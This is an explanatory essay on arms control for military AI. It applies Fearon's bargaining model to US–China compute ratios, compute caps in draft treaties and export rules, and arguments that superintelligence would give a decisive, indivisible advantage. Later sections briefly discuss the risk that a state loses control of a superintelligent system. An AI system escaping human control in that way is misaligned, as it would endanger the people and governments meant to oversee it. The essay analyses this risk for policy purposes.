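# Can military AI be divided? Bargaining over compute and the prospects for arms control

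## How states bargain over things they can and cannot split

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. These agreements often set a ratio. Between the world wars, for example, the leading naval powers fixed the relative size of their fleets by tonnage. People now ask whether rivals such as the United States and China could agree on a similar ratio for military AI, such as 50:50 or 60:40. Military AI here means the AI systems that armed forces use to fight or prepare to fight, in tasks ranging from picking targets to breaking into an enemy's networks. Its closest equivalent to tonnage is compute, meaning the chips that AI runs on and the computation they perform, because chips are easier to count than software or skill.

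The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. This is in effect a claim about shares, but in public the two governments have mostly discussed other things. Before their September 2026 summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced AI chips were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press in *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

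Whether a ratio could hold is a bargaining question, and political science's standard model of bargaining comes from the study of war.

### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its result should both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them. His model has two states, A and B, and one disputed good, represented as a line from 0 to 1. A settlement is a point x on the line, which gives A the share x and B the rest, 1 − x. For example, x could be the fraction of the land between the two states that A controls.

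In this model, A wins a war with probability p and takes the whole good; otherwise B takes it. Whoever wins, A bears a cost c_A and B a cost c_B. On average, then, fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A settlement gives A x and B 1 − x. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently if x is less than p + c_B. The settlements between those two points make up the bargaining range, the set that both sides prefer to fighting (or, in an arms race, to racing). The range exists as long as war has a cost, and its width is the total cost, c_A + c_B, unless it is cut off at 0 or 1.

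Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These add up to 0.8 because the two sides together lose 0.2 by fighting. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war.

| Settlement (A : B) | A (war worth 0.5) | B (war worth 0.3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | fights | accepts | war |
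| 0.4 : 0.6 | fights | accepts | war |
| 0.6 : 0.4 | accepts | accepts | peace |
| 0.8 : 0.2 | accepts | fights | war |
| 1 : 0 | accepts | fights | war |

The splits both sides would accept depend on their relative strength, so an equal split has no special standing. At 50:50, A does exactly as well as it would by fighting, which puts that offer at the edge of the range, while 60:40 is in the middle. *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, shows that A gets the whole surplus if it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A asks for p + c_B, here 0.7, and B has no reason to refuse.

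Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so the same number of deaths counts as a smaller cost when the winner stands to gain more. If the prize in the example grew tenfold and the damage stayed the same, each state's cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the range would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. Settlements would still exist, but the two states would have to divide the good very precisely to reach one. If advanced AI is an enormous prize, we should therefore expect a narrow range, unless a conflict over it would also do enormous damage.

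All of this assumes that the states can divide the good wherever they like. If x can only be 0 or 1, only the first and last rows of the table remain, and both end in war. At 1, B gets nothing and would rather fight for its 0.3, and at 0, A gets nothing and would rather fight for its 0.5. When no feasible split of the disputed good falls inside the bargaining range, the problem is called issue indivisibility. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain.

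This definition of indivisibility is narrower than the everyday one. A good that can be split only into large pieces may still allow a peaceful deal. If A and B could divide theirs only into thirds, A could take two thirds, about 0.67, and neither would go to war. Quarters would fail, because 0.5 gives A no more than war does and 0.75 leaves B too little. An all-or-nothing good also doesn't lead to war when one side is very weak. With p at 0.95 and the same costs, B would expect a payoff of −0.05 from fighting, so it would do better to give A the whole good.

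Fearon himself doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature, and Robert Powell, another theorist of war, later traced such cases to commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Commitment problems can also prevent a deal over a good that can be divided. So can private information. Each state knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them, so the two may miss a deal that exists.

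Fearon wrote about war, but rivals in AI mostly face a choice between a deal and a race. His arithmetic still applies if p is the chance that A comes out ahead and the costs are those of racing. As MIT's slides point out, p can also stand for the share of the good that A ends up with, so the arithmetic also covers a race that leaves the loser with something. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a related family of games by Fearon and Powell to AI. In its version, State A may gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to impose its will on rivals. State B does not know whether A would use that lead against B's sovereignty, and may start a preventive conflict out of fear. A has to show that it is willing to hold back, whereas a defender in Fearon's original games tries to show that it is willing to fight.

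### Stakes and means

In Fearon's basic model, the line from 0 to 1 represents the stakes, or what the states want, such as land, influence or control of a trade route. Warships and missiles are means of power that affect p, the probability that A wins a war. Arms control divides the means but not the stakes, so a treaty could give A 60 per cent of the warships without giving it 60 per cent of the sea.

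The means and the stakes are still connected, because the means set the terms on which states later bargain over the stakes. Suppose a treaty cuts A's forces enough that its chance of winning a war, p, falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the costs of war stay the same, the bargaining range moves from 0.5–0.7 down to 0.4–0.6. Along with its weapons, A has given up about a tenth of whatever it may later dispute with B. A government that foresees this will take it into account when bargaining over tonnage or chips, and will want to know what p any proposed ratio would produce.

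Fearon explains why the stronger state might agree to such a cut. If a rising state cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is strong, its rival has reason to attack while it still can. The rising state may therefore prefer to limit its new strength, or to transfer some of the sources of that strength to its rival. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, the others expected it to allow them gains of their own.

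Some goods are both something states bargain over and a source of military power. Fearon's main case is territory. Land brings wealth, but it may also help an army attack or defend (he mentions the Golan Heights), so handing over a piece of it changes both the division of the good (x) and the odds of winning a war (p). Compute also has both roles. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare its economic and social importance with that of internet access and perhaps of energy supply, and governments would want it even if armies had no use for it. It also has military value, since a data centre built for a bank can run an air force's models.

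Whether AI can be divided therefore depends on both whether states can divide compute and whether military power divides along with it. Two states might split chips 60-40 while the state with the larger share gets almost all the military advantage. Its p would then be close to 1, and the other state would have little reason to sign an agreement. Fearon makes a similar point about strategic land in a footnote. On this logic, fighting over land makes sense only when even the smallest feasible transfer would abruptly shift the odds of victory. If the odds move gradually, the states can keep adjusting the border.

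### Compute and its units

AI systems run on specialised chips, and data centres house thousands of them. Many of these chips descend from graphics processors, which draw images on a screen. A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is a single step of the arithmetic the chips do, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a stock of chips. Writers often blur the two by using "FLOPS" for both.

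The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, illustrates the scale of these numbers. *peak flops*, a technical reference page, calculates its top speed in a number format common in AI by multiplying 540,672 operations per tick of the chip's clock by 1.83 billion ticks per second, which gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s, or nearly 10^15. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 10^20 FLOP, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research institute Epoch AI. So a single H100 performs a little under 10^20 FLOP a day at best, and 100,000 of them would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely sustain their top speed.

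AI systems use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting it as it processes vast amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or label a vehicle in a drone's video. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but there are so many inferences that together they use most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of inference's share from around 2021, ranging from 60 per cent of machine-learning energy use at Google to 90 per cent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. An army needs compute for a large training run, unless it borrows a civilian model, and then enough chips to use the model wherever its forces operate.

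A compute limit, meaning any agreed ceiling on compute, can therefore take two forms. A run cap limits the size of a training run, in FLOP. A stock cap limits the chips a state holds, which could be measured by their number or their total speed in FLOP/s. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, used both measures, but only as thresholds for reporting to the government. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of the 100,000 H100s in the example above.

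*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them set thresholds for banning a training run outright, ranging a thousandfold from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and two of those four would also ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest cap on training runs. It also has a separate rule for clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. The two rules complement each other because sixteen H100s at top speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

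Under a run cap, a state may own as many chips as it likes and use them all for inference, so the cap affects how capable its models become but hardly affects how many copies it can run. A stock cap also covers inference, but a state can get around it in training by taking longer, since half the chips can finish the same run in twice the days. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of how caps would affect research, mentions this workaround and another, getting more out of each operation.

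A ratio like those used for navies needs a stock cap. A run cap could in principle differ between states, but the ratio would then compare their largest single training runs, not their total stocks. A compute share is the part of a total stock that an agreement allots to one state, and the present stock is very unevenly divided. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's count, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, with 1.12 million attributed to China. If the United States and China held the whole stock between them, a 60:40 ratio would give the United States about 12.1 million chips and China about 8.1 million. If China kept only its present holding, the same ratio would allow the United States about 1.7 million. The count is uncertain because somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

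## The view that compute can be divided into shares

The case for a compute ratio starts from the fact that compute is spread across millions of chips, so states can divide it finely. In Fearon's model, a good that splits only into a few large lumps can prevent a deal, because every possible division may fall outside the bargaining range. Suppose two states have 16 million chips to share, and the bargaining range gives one of them between 0.59 and 0.61 of the total. About 320,000 different splits would fall inside that range. If the two governments still failed to agree, the cause would be something other than indivisibility, such as bluffing or mistrust.

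The view that compute can be divided into shares assumes that dividing the chips also divides whatever the states want from them. Critics dispute this assumption, but there is a strong case that the chips themselves can be divided.

### Why chips and not data, algorithms or people

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a very large power supply. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the class that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their rated speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90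 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia has over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

Rivalry, which Sastry and colleagues discuss alongside excludability, is the economic property that matters most for sharing out a good. Only one party can have a given chip, and while one user runs a calculation on it, nobody else can use that capacity.

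Anyone can copy published algorithms and data at almost no cost, unlike compute, so a treaty that gave A "60 per cent" of an algorithm would mean nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people are rival, in that an engineer can work full time for only one employer, but governments have no good measure of talent. Citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and any attempt to ration where people work would conflict with civil liberties. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none.

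A trained model, however, is a file that people can copy. A state with few chips can still run a rival's model if it steals the model or if the developer has published it. A chip ratio therefore divides the capacity to train models and to run them in large numbers, but it can't ensure that only one state has a particular model. Sastry and colleagues also concede that governments will probably need other tools for dangerous systems that use little compute, and they give specialised military AI as an example. A ratio would do little to limit guidance software that runs on a few chips inside a drone.

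The concentrated supply chain makes new chips easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. They expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, or that governments could halt production altogether. But most of these firms are in the United States or in places friendly to it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could drop to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. For some years, then, a large Chinese share would consist mostly of chips that other countries had agreed to sell, and China would have to trust them to keep selling.

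### How a limit would be written

One of the most detailed texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until they know how to do it safely. A treaty to balance military power would have a different aim but would need many of the same provisions.

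Under the draft, states ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the training site. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty cannot recall those models, but the separate ceiling would forbid large upgrades to them.

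The draft also requires any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit affects almost no private owners. The drafters chose it to fit their training thresholds. At top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so 10^22 operations take about 7.3 days.

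The MIRI draft also gives 7.3 days, but it assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, with which an H100 runs twice as fast as with 16-bit, and that they manage only half their top speed. These two assumptions cancel out. With 16-bit arithmetic at half speed, the same run would take about 15 days. The owner of 16 undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitoring threshold within a week or two, but would need two to four years to reach the ban threshold.

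A developer might try to exploit number formats by claiming that an 8-bit operation should count as only half a FLOP. The draft prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. Earlier treaties have set limits this exact, and limits below what the parties already had. The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships its members had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

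A fixed compute ceiling becomes less restrictive over time because algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields) keeps improving. For this reason, the MIRI researchers would restrict research as well as training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using broad tests of what models can do with less compute.

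### Which ceilings would bind

The four ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten compare come from the MIRI draft, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Processing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | none |
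| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

The lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, would have ruled out models that were already ordinary in 2025. The MIRI researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both would be legal under a ceiling of 10^25.

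The higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed the models of 2025 but, on recent trends, constrained developers soon afterwards. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Frontier training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that the MIRI draft cites. If that trend held, a developer at the frontier would cross 10^27 about six months after Grok 4. A ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 would force companies to use less compute for training than they already did.

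The speed limits can matter more than the accompanying ceilings. Under the 10^19 FLOP/s limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, so the speed limit would constrain developers long before they reached the ceiling. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take about four months.

All four proposals set the same ceiling for everyone, but it wouldn't affect everyone equally. A ceiling of 10^27 mainly restrains those with enough chips to approach it, who for now are chiefly American companies. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI. It would give the United States and China equal votes and a veto each on the council that runs it, but it doesn't set a ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips.

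### From one ceiling to national shares

Dividing compute by ratio requires a count of how much already exists. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. It also estimates that companies had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count also appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

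If we apply those percentages to a round stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 14.4 million and China has 2 million. A two-sided deal would leave out the 3.6 million held by the rest of the world. Three rules would affect the American and Chinese holdings as follows, with equal growth listed twice because it can mean equal numbers or equal percentages.

| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
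|---|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | 14.4 | 2.0 | 88:12 |
| Parity, by splitting the existing stock | 8.2 | 8.2 | 50:50 |
| Equal growth, 5 million more each | 19.4 | 7.0 | 73:27 |
| Equal growth, 50 per cent more each | 21.6 | 3.0 | 88:12 |

Dividing the existing stock equally would move 6.2 million H100-equivalents from American to Chinese owners, about 43 per cent of the American stock. It is hard to imagine any American president signing such an agreement. A less drastic agreement would freeze the American stock at 14.4 million and let China build up to the same level, but China would need another 12.4 million and can't make nearly that many soon.

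Freezing current holdings requires no country to give up chips, but it fixes China's share at 12 per cent, the kind of permanent second place that Salib expects Beijing to refuse. Growth by equal percentages keeps the same ratio and widens the gap, although it sounds fairer. In the example, the American lead grows from 12.4 million to 18.6 million.

Growth by equal numbers is the most promising of these rules, because it shifts the ratio without taking chips from anyone. To reach 60:40, each side would have to add 22.8 million H100-equivalents, or 45.6 million between them. That is more than twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grew at the same rate after 2025, the world would produce the 45.6 million in about 16 months. Chip stocks turn over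 faster than battleship fleets ever did. Old chips soon make up a small part of the total, so a treaty that divided only new ones could change the balance within a couple of years.

Someone would still have to limit production. Sastry and colleagues consider a yearly quota on all AI chips as a way to slow AI down, but say it would raise prices, discourage investment in factories and turn chipmakers against it. They also note that a quota alone gives a government little control over who gets the chips. National shares would add that control, but would make every quota a dispute between governments as well as companies.

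The rules that both sides would prefer to racing depend on how each expects the race to go, and forecasts differ. If Huawei's output falls relative to Nvidia's, as Epoch thinks it may, China's share could shrink without a deal, and even 12 per cent might look attractive to Beijing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute will grow from about 11 to 15 per cent by 2031. A Chinese government that believed this would have less reason to accept a freeze. Both governments could therefore agree that chips are divisible and still disagree about what share China could expect without a treaty.

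### What to count, and as whose

A cap on the number of chips and a cap on their combined speed can produce very different ratios. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's chips. If A had a million TPUv7s and B had a million H100s, the ratio would be 50:50 by number of chips. By FLOP/s, A would have 2.3 million H100-equivalents to B's 1 million, or about 70:30.

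The gap can also open up after the signing. Epoch AI reports that the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in one quarter than in the quarter before, but their total computing power doubled because the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. Under a cap on the number of chips, each state would swap old chips for faster ones as quickly as it could, and the side with better factories would gain the most. A cap on FLOP/s avoids this, so FLOP/s is the better unit for a ratio.

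A chip's FLOP/s also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed, or by their 16-bit speed if they don't have an 8-bit one. The MIRI draft defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, or by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but can't do 8-bit would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft and as about half of one in Epoch's database. Negotiators could settle on a definition in an annex, but each side would push for the one that made its own chips count for less.

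Rated speed also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory and software, and that its conversions work best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Memory would matter more to an army that mostly runs finished models than the ratio implies. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute, but Epoch AI says this holds for rated FLOP/s, which may not reflect real performance. Chinese negotiators could fairly argue that their FLOP/s are less useful than American ones and ask for a larger nominal share. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep measures such as memory speed and the links between chips for secondary checks, because these are too complex and variable to serve as a clear limit.

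A rule based on current holdings would also depend on how those holdings are counted. *AI Chip Owners* attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese companies, or 5.5 per cent of the world total, but this leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to almost 9 per cent, and the extremes give 7 and 13 per cent. *Compute Forecast*'s figure of about 11 per cent comes from the same database but measures the chips' power consumption in gigawatts, which gives a larger share to whoever has less efficient chips. China's allotment from a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents could therefore be 1.1 million or 2.2 million, depending on the measure.

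Counts of data centres are also biased towards those that researchers can find. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts 67 per cent of the AI data-centre capacity it identified in 2024 in the United States. For 2030 it projects 35.3 gigawatts there and 2.5 gigawatts in China, which is about 5 per cent of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as a lower bound, since outsiders can verify only some of the systems. In a negotiation over current holdings, a state that wanted a large allotment would have reason to declare everything it had, including smuggled chips, while one that planned to cheat would have reason to leave some out.

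Compute rented across borders is also hard to assign to one state. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. The chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. *AI Chip Owners* would credit them to the American provider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, because so many customers work remotely. Epoch AI explains that US export controls generally allow this kind of rental, and its smuggling estimate leaves it out. A treaty that counted only chips on a state's own soil would encourage both sides to rent abroad, so a serious treaty would have to count rentals too.

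Most of the chips in the American share belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Under a national cap, Washington would have to divide its allotment among them or make them stop buying chips. The MIRI researchers point out that the United States has bound private industry to treaties before, for example when Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. They add that the government could take over data centres if it paid compensation.

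### Quotas in American export rules

The United States has already written numerical compute shares for other countries into law. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without a national cap. China and other countries under US arms embargoes had no allotment. Most other countries each faced a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, with separate limits for approved data-centre companies. That cap equals about 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 TPP per chip.

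The rule also divided compute within companies. An American cloud company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. So officials had already defined a legal unit, a period and a way to split the stock by country and by owner, all of which a treaty could borrow.

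The rule is much weaker evidence about whether states would agree to such shares. The countries under the caps had not negotiated them, and the United States set no ceiling on its own stock. The caps were also not properly tested, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule.

The closest thing to a ratio between the United States and China dates from January 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Under one condition, an exporter may send China no more than half as much of a given product, measured in TPP, as it ships to customers in the United States. If American buyers take a million H200s, Chinese buyers can have up to 500,000, a split of 67:33.

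That split covers only sales of the H200. It doesn't count the chips either country already has, Huawei's output, or the newer Nvidia chips that Americans can buy and Chinese companies cannot. As American customers move on from the H200, the ceiling on China's purchases stops rising, while the total American stock of chips keeps growing. Beijing can discourage its companies from buying, but Washington can change the fraction without Beijing's consent. Under a treaty, China could also hold the United States to an agreed limit.

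## The view that the military prize cannot be divided

Some writers on AI and security think that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive advantage over all the others. If they are right, two states could divide their chips exactly as a treaty required, and one of them could still win everything they were competing for.

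### What the first state would win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find that the case for an American race to superintelligence rests on the assumption that the military prize cannot be divided. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar statements, including one in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare this advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs.

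Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to such dominance, because a state that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways some analysts fear AI could remove this obstacle. A state might use AI to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that stops every missile.

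Katzke and Futerman work out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give a decisive advantage, without claiming that it would. It would have to defeat nuclear deterrents and arrive as a sudden leap. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see the danger coming and interfere. They think the case for a decisive advantage is weaker for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across most cognitive work. A state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and its rivals could do the same.

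The advantage would also have to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses a definition under which the leading state can hold its position indefinitely. A state that falls behind in fighter aircraft can build better ones and negotiate again in ten years. If the advantage were permanent, the state that fell behind could not do this, so neither government could treat a poor share as a temporary setback.

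### From divided chips to an undivided prize

A formula from the economic theory of contests shows how a finely divisible input can give a nearly indivisible result. If A has a chips and B has b chips, A's chance of prevailing is

a^m / (a^m + b^m)

and B has the remaining chance. The exponent m measures how strongly a lead in chips turns into a lead in results. When m is 0, chips make no difference and each side has an even chance. When m is 1, each chip works like a raffle ticket, so 60 per cent of the chips gives a 60 per cent chance. As m rises, the larger side becomes almost certain to win.

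We can also write A's odds as (a/b)^m. With a 60:40 split, a/b is 1.5. At m = 5 the odds are 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, which gives A an 88 per cent chance. At m = 10 they are about 58 to 1.

| Split of chips (A : B) | A's chance at m = 1 | at m = 5 | at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51 : 49 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55 : 45 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60 : 40 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

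These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than estimate the odds of a real race, which would depend on much besides chips. People who believe in a decisive advantage are in effect assuming a high m, usually because they expect AI to speed up AI research. A state with slightly better systems would then improve them slightly faster, so its lead would keep growing. Theft, imitation and military countermeasures would lower m.

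Equal stocks of chips always give each side a 50 per cent chance, however steep the contest is, so parity is still possible in theory. But when m is high, equal stocks give leaders only a coin toss for all or nothing. Fearon assumes that they would prefer a certain half, because they normally want to keep their territory and power.

Parity is also fragile. Near an even split, each percentage point of the chips that A gains raises its chance of winning by about m percentage points. If the treaty promised equal stocks and A secretly held 10 per cent more chips than B, its chance would rise from 50 to 52 per cent at m = 1, but to 72 per cent at m = 10. Algorithms 10 per cent more efficient than B's would give A the same advantage, and inspectors could not detect that advantage by counting chips.

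A steep contest also narrows the range of shares that both sides would accept. Suppose both states would sign any treaty that gave A a 50 to 70 per cent chance of prevailing. At m = 1, A could hold anything from 50 to 70 per cent of the chips. At m = 10, it could hold only 50 to about 52 per cent. If the United States and China were dividing their combined 16.4 million H100-equivalents, on the rounded figures used earlier, the acceptable range at m = 10 would span about 350,000. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 has a range of 1.3 million. Chips can therefore be divided finely enough to reach an acceptable split, but nobody can count them accurately enough to know whether a treaty has done so.

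### A prize that neither side takes

If the prize is this hard to divide, the two states could agree that neither will take it. Katzke and Futerman come close to this conclusion. They argue, for three reasons, that the assumptions behind a race also make racing self-defeating.

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has reason to attack before the rival finishes. A project of this size would be very hard to hide, so the rival could not rely on secrecy to prevent an attack. If spies can get in, the other state can steal the results and keep pace, and if they can't, it has more reason to use force. A sudden leap in capability would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and losing control of a system stronger than any army would endanger the state that built it. Even if that state kept control, the few people in charge of the superintelligence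 would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which could end democracy there.

Katzke and Futerman therefore model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The payoffs given here follow their description of the game. Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

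The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If we change the 2 to a 12, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the prize is huge and the dangers small will prefer the 12. Katzke and Futerman describe such a case, in which a government goes ahead because it sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20 per cent risk that its rival will otherwise build one. They argue that a technology powerful enough to justify the 12 would also bring much larger dangers.

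*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, along with states' capacity and uncertainty. It finds that a mutual moratorium currently appears to serve a state's own interest only under limited conditions, but that governments may be coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would broaden those conditions.

This kind of agreement lies outside Fearon's line from 0 to 1, because the two shares no longer add up to the whole. It also calls for a different compute limit: to stop both states from building superintelligence, negotiators would want a low run cap that applied equally to each. The ratio between their stocks of chips would matter mainly for how quickly either could break out of the agreement. If the military prize can't be divided, a treaty about compute may still be possible, but it would look more like a ban than like the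 naval ratios.

### Compensating the side that goes without

Fearon was doubtful about indivisible disputes in 1995 because states can usually compensate whichever side goes without. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Fearon thought that when leaders fail to use these devices, the reason is usually domestic politics or some other mechanism. In the nineteenth century, for example, nationalism made land much harder for rulers to trade.

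In the example where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, A could take the whole of an indivisible prize and pay B between 0.3 and 0.5 of its value, which would leave both better off than fighting. This could work for a province, but for superintelligence A would have to pay 30 to 50 per cent of the value of world dominance. Neither government has anything worth that much today, so A would have to pay most of it later, out of its winnings. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that sums that are large today might seem trivial if powerful AI made the world far richer.

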